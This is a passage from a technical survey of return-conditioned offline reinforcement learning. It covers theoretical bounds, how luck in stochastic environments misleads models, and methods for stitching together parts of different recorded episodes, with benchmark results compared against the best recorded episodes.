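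Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that any target that improves on the demonstrator needs exponentially many episodes, but by their own theorem, this should apply only to targets that favour the good branch. The demonstrator averages about 0.3 points but earns exactly 2 in about 2% of episodes, so a model with a target of 2 can learn to earn 2. With a realistic amount of data, though, the model can't get anywhere near the optimum. In 1,000 episodes, the best recorded return would be around 4 or 5 points, however large $H$ is.

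Dynamic programming avoids the problem because it learns from single steps. About 5% of episodes include the right action on the good branch at least once, so a hundred episodes will almost certainly contain an example. From one such step, a value-learning method can work out that the action earns 1 point and leaves the agent in the same state. Working backwards from the end, it assigns that state a value of 1 with one step left, 2 with two steps left, and so on up to nearly $H$. This works because the same state keeps recurring. If every step had its own state, the later steps of the good branch would be as rare in the data as the long episodes that contain them.

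Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that labelling whole episodes instead of individual steps isn't the main cause of the ceiling. Their value-learning method receives only each episode's total reward. It fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals, then learns a cautious value function from them. If the data cover each step of the best policy well, the number of episodes it needs grows with $H^4$, while the known lower bound for data with step-by-step rewards grows with $H^3$. The method therefore needs more data, but not exponentially more. The coin-tossing task has this coverage, because the demonstrator takes the right action half the time at every step.

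The exception is an all-or-nothing outcome. If the coin-tosser won a prize only by getting all 20 steps right, almost every episode would be labelled zero. Ren and Xie prove that any offline method may need on the order of $2^H$ episodes in this case. Replacing return conditioning with a value function doesn't help in such tasks.

### Comparing the bounds

A network trained on $N$ recorded episodes only approximates the ideal conditioned policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the resulting loss and compare it with bounds for filtered cloning and value learning. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the error from a network that is too small.

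| Method | What the data must cover | Loss from finite data |
|---|---|---|
| Return conditioning | The target return, in every state | $\frac{C_f}{\alpha_f} H^2 N^{-1/4}$ |
| Filtered cloning of the top fraction $\rho$ | Returns above the cutoff | $C_\rho H^2 (\rho N)^{-1/4}$ |
| Value learning | The best policy's states and actions | $H^2 \sqrt{C/N}$ |

Each $C$ measures how much more often the ideal policy visits some state (or takes some action there) than the data do.

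Filtered cloning has almost the same theory as return conditioning. When the environment is nearly deterministic, the clone's return is guaranteed to come close to the cutoff, the lowest return that passes the filter. Filtered cloning differs mainly in training on only the $\rho N$ episodes that pass. Competing with the best policy may require an exponentially small $\rho$, which leaves hardly any data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore expect return conditioning to do better when the discarded episodes are informative.

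But the bounds don't favour return conditioning. In them, filtering to the top 10% of episodes multiplies the loss by about 1.8 ($10^{1/4}$), while conditioning on a return that only 10% of episodes achieve multiplies it by 10. These upper bounds may be loose, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better, but it is consistent with the near-tie that Omori and colleagues found on sparse-reward benchmarks.

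Value learning requires *Bellman completeness*, a demanding condition, though it doesn't need a deterministic environment or a well-chosen target. If the method takes any value function its network can represent and works backwards one step, the network must be able to represent the result too. A larger network doesn't always fix this. Zhou and colleagues constructed a family of environments in which a two-layer value network must grow in proportion to the number of states to satisfy the condition, while a return-conditioned policy needs only a fixed number of neurons. Return conditioning has the advantage in those environments because the data include optimal episodes, so matching the best recorded episode is enough.

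### Point-mass experiments

To see whether the coverage problem affects real neural networks, Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving around a plane with a goal region in the centre. The demonstrator was a random walk that drifted towards the top right, and each dataset had 100 episodes of 400 steps. They changed only the reward:

- The *dense* reward is 1 in the goal region and fades with distance from it.
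- The *sparse* reward is 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.
- The *"ring of fire"* reward is 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.

The tests covered two return-conditioned models, the Decision Transformer and RvS, which uses a simple feed-forward network. Both did well with dense rewards, though not as well as implicit Q-learning (IQL), a value-learning method. Both did poorly with sparse rewards, and neither got a positive return in the ring of fire.

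The ring has a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time losing points than gaining them. Most episodes that reach the goal therefore score worse than episodes that never go near it. The return label then steers the model away from the goal, even though the data contain steps that lead there. The random walk is the same in all three versions, so the differences come from how often a high return occurs and how reliably it indicates good behaviour.

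Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value learning beat return conditioning on most of the D4RL datasets they tried. The gap was largest in the AntMaze tasks, where the demonstrators act very randomly and few episodes are good from start to finish.

The clearest win for return conditioning came from a small set of good human demonstrations, 25 episodes in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer beat IQL and both kinds of cloning on this dataset, while TD3+BC, a simpler value-learning method, was very unstable. With 5,000 episodes from an expert policy, value learning recovered. The pen task has dense rewards, which may explain why the result differs from the Robomimic tests that Bhargava and colleagues ran on human data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared algorithms with each other, so the pen result doesn't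 establish that the model outperformed the people who supplied the demonstrations. They used three seeds and reported the best of several settings for each method.

### Giving rare high returns more weight

The bounds contain $1/\alpha_f$, so an obvious remedy is to make high returns more common during training. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort episodes into 20 groups by return and sample the high-return groups more often, while correcting for group size so that tiny groups don't dominate. They also add a safeguard for feed-forward networks. Their full method raised scores on the D4RL running tasks by 18% for RvS and 8% for the Decision Transformer.

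Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the 2022 theorem in *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their bound depends on two coverage probabilities, one for the target in use and one for the best achievable return, and the loss grows as either shrinks. To address this, they add a training term that pulls the model towards an expert policy on a set of expert episodes. They prove that, for a standard type of policy, this is equivalent to giving each of those episodes extra weight.

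Reweighting alone can't raise the ceiling, because it changes how often the network trains on each recorded episode without adding new ones. Yet the full model, the Return-rebalanced Value-regularized Decision Transformer (RVDT), averaged 91.2 on the nine D4RL running datasets, against 76.2 for the Decision Transformer. It beat the best recorded episode on seven of them, some by a wide margin. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, it scored 53.8, against 42.4 for the best episode.

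RVDT also has a learned value function, which the 2022 theorem does not cover, and this is the more likely reason it beat the best recorded episode. Another model, QT, which has a value function but no explicit reweighting, averaged 89.4 and beat the best episode on six of the nine datasets.

Bai and colleagues also tested the components separately on three running tasks:

| Model | Extra weight on expert episodes | Value function | Random actions | Average score |
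|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | no | no | no | 100.6 |
| Reweighted version | yes | no | yes | 104.0 |
| QT | no | yes | no | 105.6 |
| RVDT, deterministic | yes | yes | no | 106.1 |
| Value function only | no | yes | yes | 104.1 |
| RVDT | yes | yes | yes | 109.1 |

Reweighting alone appears to gain 3.4 points, but the reweighted model, unlike the Decision Transformer, also chooses its actions with some randomness. Among the models with a value function, the extra weight adds 5 points when actions are random and only half a point when they are deterministic. A model trained on duplicated expert episodes, without a value function, scored 103.7, almost the same as with the more elaborate training term.

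## What goes wrong when outcomes depend on luck?

A high return can come from good choices or luck, and the return label is the same either way. A model conditioned on that label can therefore learn to copy risky actions that happened to succeed. The 2022 guarantee for return conditioning avoids this problem by assuming a nearly deterministic environment. In a more random environment, the model can do worse than one that simply imitates its demonstrators.

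### Two bets

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with two problems that last a single step. Both include a chance parameter, which is 0.1 in the table.

| Problem | Action | Demonstrator's frequency | Reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safe | 50% | always 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First | Gamble | 50% | 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.1 |
| Second | Good | 10% | 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.9 |
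| Second | Poor | 90% | 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.1 |

In the first problem, the highest return on record is 1, so a user who wants the maximum would naturally ask for 1. Only the gamble ever earned exactly 1. The reweighting formula from the previous section gives

$$\pi(\text{safe} \mid g = 1) = 0.5 \times \frac{0}{0.5 \times 0.1} = 0$$

The model always gambles and averages 0.1, although the demonstrator averaged 0.5. More data wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. Asking for 0.9 would help, because the model would then always take the safe action and earn 0.9, which is the best any policy can do. But the user has to know to ask for 0.9, and the data make 1 look achievable. As Liu and colleagues note, the best achievable return in a stochastic environment has to be estimated, which is also a problem for models trained to predict the highest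 return.

In the second problem, no target works. The only recorded returns are 0 and 1, and a target of 1 gives

$$\pi(\text{good} \mid g = 1) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

The poor action rarely succeeds, but the demonstrator chose it nine times as often, so it accounts for half of the successes. The model therefore splits evenly between the two actions and averages 0.5. This is well above the demonstrator's average of 0.18, so the model passes the first two yardsticks, but it is well below the best possible average of 0.9. With a target of 0, the model averages about 0.11. Filtered cloning on the successful episodes also averages 0.5, because it copies the same even mixture. A value-learning method picks the good action by comparing the two actions' average rewards.

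In both problems the best recorded episode earned 1, which no policy can average.

In longer episodes, the Decision Transformer's run-time loop can make the problem worse. After a gamble fails and earns nothing, the target return is unchanged but fewer steps remain to reach it, which can push the model towards gambles that are even less likely to succeed.

### Labels that carry no information about luck

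*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proposes changing the label. One of its test problems is a gambling game with three actions. The first always pays 1, the second pays 1 or loses 6, and the third pays 5 or loses 15. A model given a target return of 5 chooses the third action, and a model given a target of 1 chooses a mixture of the first two, so no target makes it choose only the first action.

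ESPER sorts episodes into clusters and replaces each episode's return with the average return of its cluster. This works only if the clusters reflect the demonstrators' choices and not the luck that followed. If a method sorted the second problem's episodes by whether they won, the winning cluster would average 1, which is the return those episodes already had, so the replacement would not help. If it sorted them by action, the clusters would average 0.9 and 0.1, and a target of 0.9 would select the good action every time.

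The formal condition is that the cluster label $z$ must not help anyone predict the next state once they know the current state and action:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Training has three phases:

1. A network assigns a label to each episode. It does well if the label helps to predict the demonstrators' actions, and badly if a second network can use the label to predict the next state.
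2. Another network estimates the average return that goes with each label.
3. A Decision Transformer trains as usual, but with the estimated average in place of the recorded return.

Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and on 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. A perfect score in each game is 1, and the results are averages over three seeds. On Connect Four, ESPER scored almost 1, the Decision Transformer 0.8, and the value-learning method CQL about 0.6. On 2048, ESPER scored about 0.8, the Decision Transformer 0.6 and CQL 0.7. The Connect Four result is less certain because the paper reports the Decision Transformer's score as 0.8 in its results table but as no more than 0.2 in its text.

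### Dichotomy of Control

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) removes luck from the label more thoroughly. Its example is a choice between a guaranteed 10 points and a 1% chance of 100. A model conditioned on 100 points picks the 1% chance, which is worth 1 point on average.

In their method, a network compresses the future part of an episode into a label $z$, and the policy learns to predict actions from the history, the current state and $z$. The constraint uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Write $I$ for mutual information and $h_t$ for everything that has happened up to and including the current state. Given $h_t$ and the action, the label must reveal nothing about the next reward or the next state:

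$$I(z; r_t \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad I(z; s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = 0$$

To enforce this approximately, the method trains another network to use the label to distinguish the real reward and next state from randomly drawn ones, and penalises the label whenever that network succeeds.

At the start of an episode, Dichotomy of Control samples many plausible labels, estimates the average return for each with a learned value function, and conditions its policy on the label with the highest estimate. This makes it a reward-maximising model, and the user doesn't set a target return.

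Yang and colleagues prove that, if the data match the environment's true probabilities and the networks learn perfectly, the policy's average return equals the estimate for its label. An episode's probability, given its label, is the product of its action, reward and next-state probabilities. The constraint ensures that the reward and next-state probabilities match the environment's, and the policy reproduces the action probabilities. Running the policy therefore produces episodes with that label, both lucky and unlucky, in the same proportions as in the data.

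This guarantee means that conditioning on the best label does at least as well as the demonstrators do on average, because their average is a weighted average of the label values. It doesn't ensure that the method matches the best stitched policy, and Yang and colleagues say their method doesn't address stitching.

### How the two methods differ

ESPER's condition covers luck in the next state but not in the reward. In the two bets above, all the luck is in the reward, so the condition as written wouldn't rule out sorting episodes by whether the bet won, unless the state records the result.

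ESPER also gives its policy only a cluster's average return, not the cluster itself. If one group of episodes passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, with equal average returns, the policy may blend the two routes. Yang and colleagues avoid this by giving the policy the cluster label.

Yang and colleagues also found an error in ESPER's theory. Paster and colleagues had claimed that, under their condition, a policy that sees only the current state and the label produces exactly the episodes that belong to that label. Yang and colleagues' counterexample is an environment with no randomness in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. One cluster contains the episodes 00 and 11, and the other contains 01 and 10. Within the first cluster, each choice is 0 half the time, so a policy without memory chooses at random both times and often produces 01. Paster and colleagues acknowledge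 the error in an appendix. Yang and colleagues' own theorem still holds in this example because it guarantees only the right average return, not the right set of episodes.

A simpler remedy is to limit how much information about the future the label can hold. Yang and colleagues argue that this involves a bad trade-off, since a tight limit also removes information about the demonstrators' choices and a loose one lets luck back in. They included this alternative in their experiments, which used five seeds:

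- *The second bet.* With 1,000 samples and the chance parameter between 0.1 and 0.5, return conditioning and filtered cloning were always indifferent between the two actions. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average throughout.
- *FrozenLake, a grid world with slippery ice.* Each dataset had 100 episodes from a trained agent that sometimes acted at random. With 30% random actions, the Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. With 70%, it was hardly better than plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably.
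- *Simulated robots with noise added to their actions.* Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer, with larger gains on harder tasks such as a humanoid. The simpler remedy usually helped too, but it failed on one task when its limit was badly set.

Plain cloning roughly matches the demonstrators' average, so the FrozenLake result is evidence that the method beats that average. The experiments don't show that it beats the best recorded episode.

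### Opponents who play badly

A player can also get lucky when the opponent makes a mistake. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques et al., 2024) proves that, in a game without chance, a return-conditioned policy is guaranteed to reach its target if the opponent behaves like the opponents in the recorded episodes that reached it. Those opponents may have been unusually weak. ESPER's averages don't solve this, because they include the recorded opponents' mistakes.

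Tang and colleagues instead relabel each action with its worst-case return, assuming that the opponent picks the most damaging recorded reply and that the player then responds as well as possible. They estimate this return with *expectile regression*, which penalises errors in one direction more than the other and so moves the estimate towards a minimum or maximum.

Each model trained on Connect Four games that mixed near-random and near-optimal play. The model moves first and scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

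| Opponent's share of optimal moves | Decision Transformer | ESPER | Worst-case labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

Worst-case labels helped against every imperfect opponent, but against the weaker ones the gain was little more than the noise. All three models lost almost every game against a perfect opponent, even though the first player can always force a win in Connect Four. Worst-case labels can be too pessimistic. When Tang and colleagues pushed the estimate closer to the true minimum, the score against a half-random opponent eventually fell.

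Many games involve both chance and an opponent. The 2024 method ignores chance when it estimates the worst case, so a rare high payoff can still distort its estimate. Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, give an example in which one action is worth 8 points for certain, while the opponent's best reply to another leads to a 90% chance of 5 points and a 10% chance of 15. The 2025 method averages over chance before taking the worst case over the opponent, so it values the risky action at 6 and selects the certain 8. It had the best worst-case results across five small games, but the training data covered every possible episode, which would be impossible in a game of realistic size.

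### How much does luck matter in practice?

Luck doesn't explain the results on the standard robot benchmarks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that none of their D4RL tasks has random dynamics, and Bhargava and colleagues describe all of their D4RL, Robomimic and Atari tasks as deterministic. The Decision Transformer's shortfalls on these benchmarks must have other causes, such as poor return coverage, and its successes there don't show how well it would do in random environments.

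Bhargava and colleagues ran a separate test with randomness and found that CQL was the best choice when high randomness was combined with poor data. However, according to *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026), that test added noise only after training on deterministic data. The training labels therefore contained no lucky returns, and the test measured how well the models handle unexpected outcomes. Benchmarks designed for randomness are recent. *STORI* (2025) adds several kinds of randomness to Atari games because its developers found no comprehensive benchmark for it.

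Helson and colleagues trained on data in which outcomes depended on chance from the start. Their agents control when phones connect to each of three base stations in a simulated network. The data are 500 episodes from an expert agent and 500 from a partly trained one. Scores follow the D4RL convention, with this expert's average set to 100. The researchers also tested the Critic-Guided Decision Transformer, which adds a learned estimate of expected return to training.

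| Source of randomness | Decision Transformer | Critic-guided version | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users move within small areas | 95.1 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| Users move freely | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Users move freely and signals fade at random | 47.7 | 80.4 | 94.0 |

Each score is an average over 30 test episodes. With free movement the standard deviations are around 50 or more, so the gaps in the second row are too small to tell us much. The Decision Transformer's 46-point deficit in the last row is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Fading affects only the rewards, as luck does in the two bets.

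Another experiment fits the explanation that lucky episodes mislead the model. With free movement, the partly trained agent sometimes beat the expert by chance. When Helson and colleagues removed half of the expert's episodes, a larger share of the high returns came from these lucky runs, and the Decision Transformer's score fell from 81.5 to 59.9. CQL's score fell only to 81.4. The Decision Transformer's score did not change when they instead removed half of the partly trained agent's episodes. In the phone network, none of the three models matched the expert's average, so none surpassed its best demonstrator.

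## Can a model combine the good parts of different episodes?

An ordinary return-conditioned model can't reliably combine the good parts of different episodes, an ability called stitching. This is a large part of why its scores so rarely exceed that of the best recorded episode. The best policy that stitching could produce, which Liu and colleagues call the "in-distribution optimal stitched policy", can outperform that episode. Several remedies keep the imitation objective but change the return labels, the data or the amount of history the model sees. Some of them produce policies that outperform every recorded episode, mostly in mazes.

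### Two episodes that cross

Zhuang and colleagues use a small maze to explain the difficulty. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, hitting a bomb loses 1 point, and every other square is worth nothing. The record contains two episodes. One starts at the entrance, passes through a junction and never reaches the goal, so its return is 0. The other starts somewhere else, passes through the same junction and reaches the goal, so its return is 1. The best route from the entrance follows the first episode to the junction and then the second episode to the goal, so every step of it is in the record.

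If the user asks for a return of 0, the model follows the first episode to the junction, because that episode starts at the entrance with a return-to-go of 0. The model collects no reward on the way, so its target is still 0 at the junction. The recorded action for that target leads away from the goal, and the model takes it.

Suppose the user asks for 1 instead. The best route does earn 1, and asking for 1 would lead the network to take the correct turn at the junction. But no recorded episode that started at the entrance earned 1, so the training data doesn't determine what the network does from that position, and it might walk into the bomb.

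A target of 0 at the entrance and 1 at the junction would work, but the run-time loop can't produce it because the loop only subtracts the rewards received. The target would rise from 0 to 1 only after a reward of −1, and only the bomb gives that reward in the maze.

Even unlimited data may not let a model combine the good parts of different episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a two-step problem with two groups of demonstrators. One group starts at A, moves to a junction half the time, and always makes the wrong choice there. The other group starts elsewhere and always makes the right choice, which earns 1 point. However many episodes the groups record, none includes both the move from A to the junction and the right choice. A model that starts at A with a target of 0 never earns anything.

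If someone manually changed the target to 1 at the junction, a model that sees only the current state would succeed whenever it reached the junction, which is half the time. A Decision Transformer would still fail, because it also sees that it came from A, and no demonstrator who came from A made the right choice. The fixed target is therefore only part of the problem, because a long history also keeps the model from switching to better choices made in other episodes.

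### Stitching by accident

A neural network might still do something sensible with a return it has never seen in a given state. To test this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues built two datasets with their simulated point mass, adding a wall that limits the paths to the goal:

- *Stitch-easy* has two kinds of episode. Some begin at the test's starting area and move upwards. Others begin on the left side and move towards the goal.
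- *Stitch-hard* adds a third kind, which begins at the starting area and goes right. Going right is now the most common action there.

On stitch-easy, the feed-forward model RvS, which sees only the current state, did almost as well as the value-learning methods and better than filtered cloning. The Decision Transformer failed completely. It always continued to the top of the board, as every recorded episode from the starting area does. On stitch-hard, RvS also failed, doing no better than filtered cloning.

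Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the apparent stitching on stitch-easy came from the demonstrators' average behaviour, not from return conditioning. When RvS was given a return it had never seen in the starting state, it fell back on that average behaviour. On stitch-easy that meant going up, which happened to lead to states where the return label pointed towards the goal. On stitch-hard it meant going right, and RvS struggled. A model can therefore pass a stitching test because of how the data are laid out, so a good test has to include distracting episodes. TD3+BC, a value-learning method with a cloning term, also struggled on stitch-hard, perhaps because the cloning term made it imitate the distracting episodes.

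### Stitching as generalisation

The maze can also be seen as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. The network has seen the entrance and a return of 1, but never the two together. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, 2024) develops this view for models that receive a goal to reach instead of a return. It treats stitching as a form of combinatorial generalisation, in which a model has to perform well on pairs of states and goals that it saw separately in training but never together.

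This implies that supervised methods shouldn't be expected to stitch even with very large datasets and networks, because more examples of the same pairs add no information about the missing ones. Ghugare built datasets to test this, and the supervised methods failed on them. Ghugare then used data augmentation, which adds artificial training examples made from the recorded ones. In the maze, that would mean adding examples that pair the entrance with the goal that only the second episode reached. With augmentation across time, the same supervised methods completed tasks whose start and goal had never appeared together in training. No single recorded episode shows how to complete such a task, so the methods did more than copy a good episode.

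Zhou and colleagues prove two related limits on return-conditioned models, both in deterministic environments where the data include every action in every state.

The first limit applies to models whose only inputs are the current state and the return-to-go. For any such method, there is a problem where it scores at least half a point below the optimum. The proof uses two environments with different rewards but identical recorded states, returns-to-go and actions. The method therefore learns the same policy in both, and that policy fails in at least one.

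The second limit applies to Decision Transformers with any length of history. The proof uses two mediocre episodes with the same return and different first actions. When the model is conditioned on a higher return than either episode earned, it can't identify the better first action. The proof assumes that the model generalises to unfamiliar inputs by mixing the behaviour of recorded episodes. Ghugare's results suggest that the right extra data can make the input familiar, so that this assumption no longer matters.

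### Relabelling returns with learned values

One way to supply the missing combination is to correct the labels. The first episode in the maze has a return-to-go of 0 at the entrance, but someone at the entrance could have earned 1. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, replace such labels with better ones in three steps:

1. Train a value function on the record with CQL.
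2. Go through each episode backwards and replace its returns-to-go wherever the learned value is higher.
3. Train an ordinary Decision Transformer on the new labels.

Writing $\hat V(s_t)$ for the learned value of a state, the rule for the second step is

$$\hat R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\left(\hat R_t, \hat V(s_t)\right)$$

In the maze, suppose CQL has learned that the junction is worth 1. The first episode's wrong turn at the junction keeps its label of 0. The step before the junction gets $0 + \max(0, 1) = 1$, and so do the earlier steps back to the entrance. A user can now ask for a return of 1 at the entrance, and the model will take the path to the junction.

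The rule takes the maximum because CQL is designed to underestimate returns. An underestimate that is still higher than the recorded return must be closer to the best achievable return. Where CQL has learned little, the rule keeps the recorded return. The final training is plain imitation, but the method still relies on dynamic programming through its labels.

Relabelling does not solve the history problem, however. The training data still contain no episode that came from the entrance and turned towards the goal, so a model that conditions on a long history has to generalise at the junction.

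The clearest test used a 6-by-6 grid in which each step subtracts 10 points and reaching the goal adds 100. The data were 100 episodes of random play, with all those that had a positive return removed. The best remaining episode scored −10, the average was −415.5, and the optimum is 50. At the end of training, the relabelled model averaged 31.1, CQL 38.0 and the plain Decision Transformer −18.1. Yamagata and colleagues' main reported result for the relabelled model is higher, at 42.2, but it comes from the best checkpoint during training, which can only be identified by testing in the environment. The relabelled model's final score of 31.1 is still far above that of the best episode in the data.

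They also used D4RL's Maze2D tasks, in which a ball has to reach a fixed goal. These scores are for the versions that give reward only at the goal:

| Maze | Best recorded episode | Decision Transformer | Relabelled | Relabelled, with discounting | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21.1 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 | 94.7 |
| Medium | 12.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 | 41.8 |
| Large | 16.9 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 | 49.6 |

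CQL discounts distant rewards slightly, so its values are too low far from the goal and are rarely the maximum. The discounted version fixes this by applying the same discount to the returns-to-go, but Yamagata and colleagues used a different discount for the large maze than for the others.

With relabelling, the model beat the best recorded episode on all three mazes, though only narrowly on the medium maze without discounting. But the best recorded episode is easier to beat than it seems. In the small maze, the best 5% of recorded episodes average only 129 steps, while D4RL's test episodes last 300, and the ball keeps earning points for as long as it stays at the goal. This is probably why the plain Decision Transformer also beat the best recorded episode there. The gap between the plain and relabelled models is better evidence of stitching.

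On the running robots, relabelling did not raise the average score. Across the medium and medium-replay datasets, the relabelled model averaged 53.6, the Decision Transformer 55.6 and CQL 70.7. Yamagata and colleagues note that most of these datasets already contain good episodes, so there is less to gain from correcting labels. To test this, they removed the best episodes from Hopper medium-replay in increasing proportions. The Decision Transformer never beat the best remaining episode. The relabelled model did so after about 40% of the episodes were removed, and CQL did so as soon as any were. Relabelling showed no clear benefit in the same experiment on the other two robots.

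CQL usually did better by itself, so the reason to train a transformer on top of it is reliability. When all the reward arrived at the end of the episode, CQL scored below 10 on all three medium-replay datasets. The relabelled model averaged 43.0 across the six datasets because it could still use the recorded returns, but the plain Decision Transformer averaged 50.8. Nearly half of that difference came from Walker2d medium-replay, where CQL overestimated the values and so produced wrong labels. The relabelled model scored 29.6 there, and the plain Decision Transformer scored 51.6.

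Later work has had mixed results with learned corrections. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using the relabelling rule while training a policy with a diffusion world model, which generates predicted futures. The gain was small compared with an established method for calculating values over several steps, and the final design left relabelling out.

In *DaCe-DT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct the run-time target instead of the labels. They train one model on many robot-arm tasks and use a value function, learned by bootstrapping, to adjust the target during the episode. This addresses the maze problem because the target can rise at the junction. They warn that biased values can produce unattainable targets and false places to stitch. Their full method beat the previous best by about 13% on data from imperfect demonstrators, but it also changes how the model chooses its example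 episodes, so the correction accounts for only part of the gain.

### Choosing how much history to keep

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) instead varies how much history the model uses. Suppose two recorded episodes share a middle state. A model that uses the history before that state will continue the same episode, because that is what always happened in the data. Without that history, it could continue either one. Dropping the history is useful only when the current episode is going badly, so the model has to choose how much to use at each step.

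At run time, the procedure works as follows:

1. The model considers several lengths of recent history, from one step up to the maximum.
2. For each length, it estimates the highest return-to-go that followed similar histories in the record. Wu and colleagues train this estimate by expectile regression, with the setting close to the maximum.
3. It keeps the length with the highest estimate and discards anything older.
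4. It predicts a range of possible returns from the shortened history, shifts the probabilities towards the high ones, and chooses an action to match.

The user doesn't set a target, and the model doesn't need to receive rewards while it runs.

If the estimates in the second step were exact, a longer history could tie with a shorter one but never beat it, because every recorded episode that matches the longer history also matches the shorter one. The preference for long histories when things are going well must therefore come from ties and estimation errors.

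The estimates come from returns that recorded episodes earned, so the method uses no dynamic programming. This makes it simpler than relabelling but more short-sighted. At the junction, the estimates reflect an episode that went on to earn 1. At the entrance, they leave out any value that depends on a later switch between episodes, because no recorded episode made that switch. The model finds the goal in the maze only because the first episode leads to the junction anyway.

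The table compares Wu and colleagues' scores with the best recorded episodes.

| Dataset | Best recorded episode | Decision Transformer, rerun | Elastic Decision Transformer | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 99.5 | 60.7 | 63.5 | 63.8 |
| Walker2d medium | 92.0 | 71.9 | 72.8 | 79.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 45.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 98.6 | 61.9 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
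| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 43.3 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 42.4 | 34.9 | 37.8 | 44.1 |

The elastic model beat the best single demonstrator on five of the six datasets, all except HalfCheetah medium-replay, but it never beat the best recorded episode. Wu and colleagues call the results strong evidence of stitching. That overstates the case, because a model could also reach these scores by imitating good episodes more consistently. The gains also depend on the baseline. On the Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay datasets, the improvement is 6 to 8 points rather than around 30 when measured against Chen and colleagues' original Decision Transformer, which scored 82.7 and 66.6.

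There is better evidence that the choice of history length matters. Wu and colleagues tested the same model on eight datasets, these six and two for the four-legged Ant robot. It averaged 60.5 with a fixed history of 5 steps, 63.5 with 20 steps, and 71.3 when it chose the length itself. Most of the gain came on medium-replay data, even though the model chose short histories more often on the medium datasets, where one policy produced all the episodes and their paths cross frequently. Medium-replay episodes come from many policies that visit different states, so there are fewer places to switch, but switching away from a bad episode helps more.

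Evaluating histories of several lengths before each action slows the model down. Wu and colleagues reduce the delay by checking only every second length, but they still list speed as an obstacle to real-time use.

If the history is cut only at run time, the model still trains on whole episodes, including their poor parts. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Return Greedy Slicing*, cut the training data too. Their method learns to estimate the distribution of future returns for each state and action, then uses optimistic estimates from that distribution to pick out the best stretches of each episode for the transformer to train on. At run time it also shortens the history, so that the model's inputs resemble its training data. Xu and colleagues report significant improvements to transformer-based methods on several benchmarks. However, a method can beat other transformers and still score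 below the best recorded episode, so these results don't establish that it passes the third yardstick.

### Generating the missing episodes

Zhou and colleagues leave the transformer's handling of history aside and create the episodes that the record lacks. Their method, model-based return-conditioned supervised learning (MBRCSL), has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. This is a learned simulator.
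2. Train a behaviour clone on all the data.
3. Run the clone inside the simulator from recorded starting states, and keep only the imagined episodes whose predicted return is higher than that of the best recorded episode.
4. Train a return-conditioned policy on the imagined episodes that remain.

The stitching happens by chance in the third step. In Zhuang and colleagues' maze, the clone's only input is the current state, so its choice at the junction can't depend on which episode it has been following, and it sometimes turns towards the goal. The method in effect merges all the demonstrators into one whose choices depend only on the current state. It uses supervised learning and forward simulation, without dynamic programming. But good combinations can be extremely rare, as in the earlier coin-tossing task.

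This method scored 91.5 in Zhou and colleagues' maze, against 71.8 for the best recorded episode. This is the clearest result in this group, because no episode in the data followed the direct route to the goal and the margin is nearly three times the spread between seeds.

The next experiments used three tasks with a simulated robot arm, each with two phases, such as opening a drawer and then grasping the object inside. In some recorded episodes, the robot attempts only the first phase. In others, it starts with the first phase already complete and attempts only the second. The robot earns 1 point for completing the second phase and nothing otherwise.

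| Task | Recorded success, first phase | Recorded success, second phase | Plain cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | MBRCSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an object and place it in a tray | about 40% | about 90% | 7% | 0% | 22% | 48% |
| Open a drawer and grasp the object | about 70% | about 60% | 38% | 0% | 11% | 51% |
| Close one drawer, open another and grasp | about 90% | about 60% | 61% | 0% | 34% | 68% |

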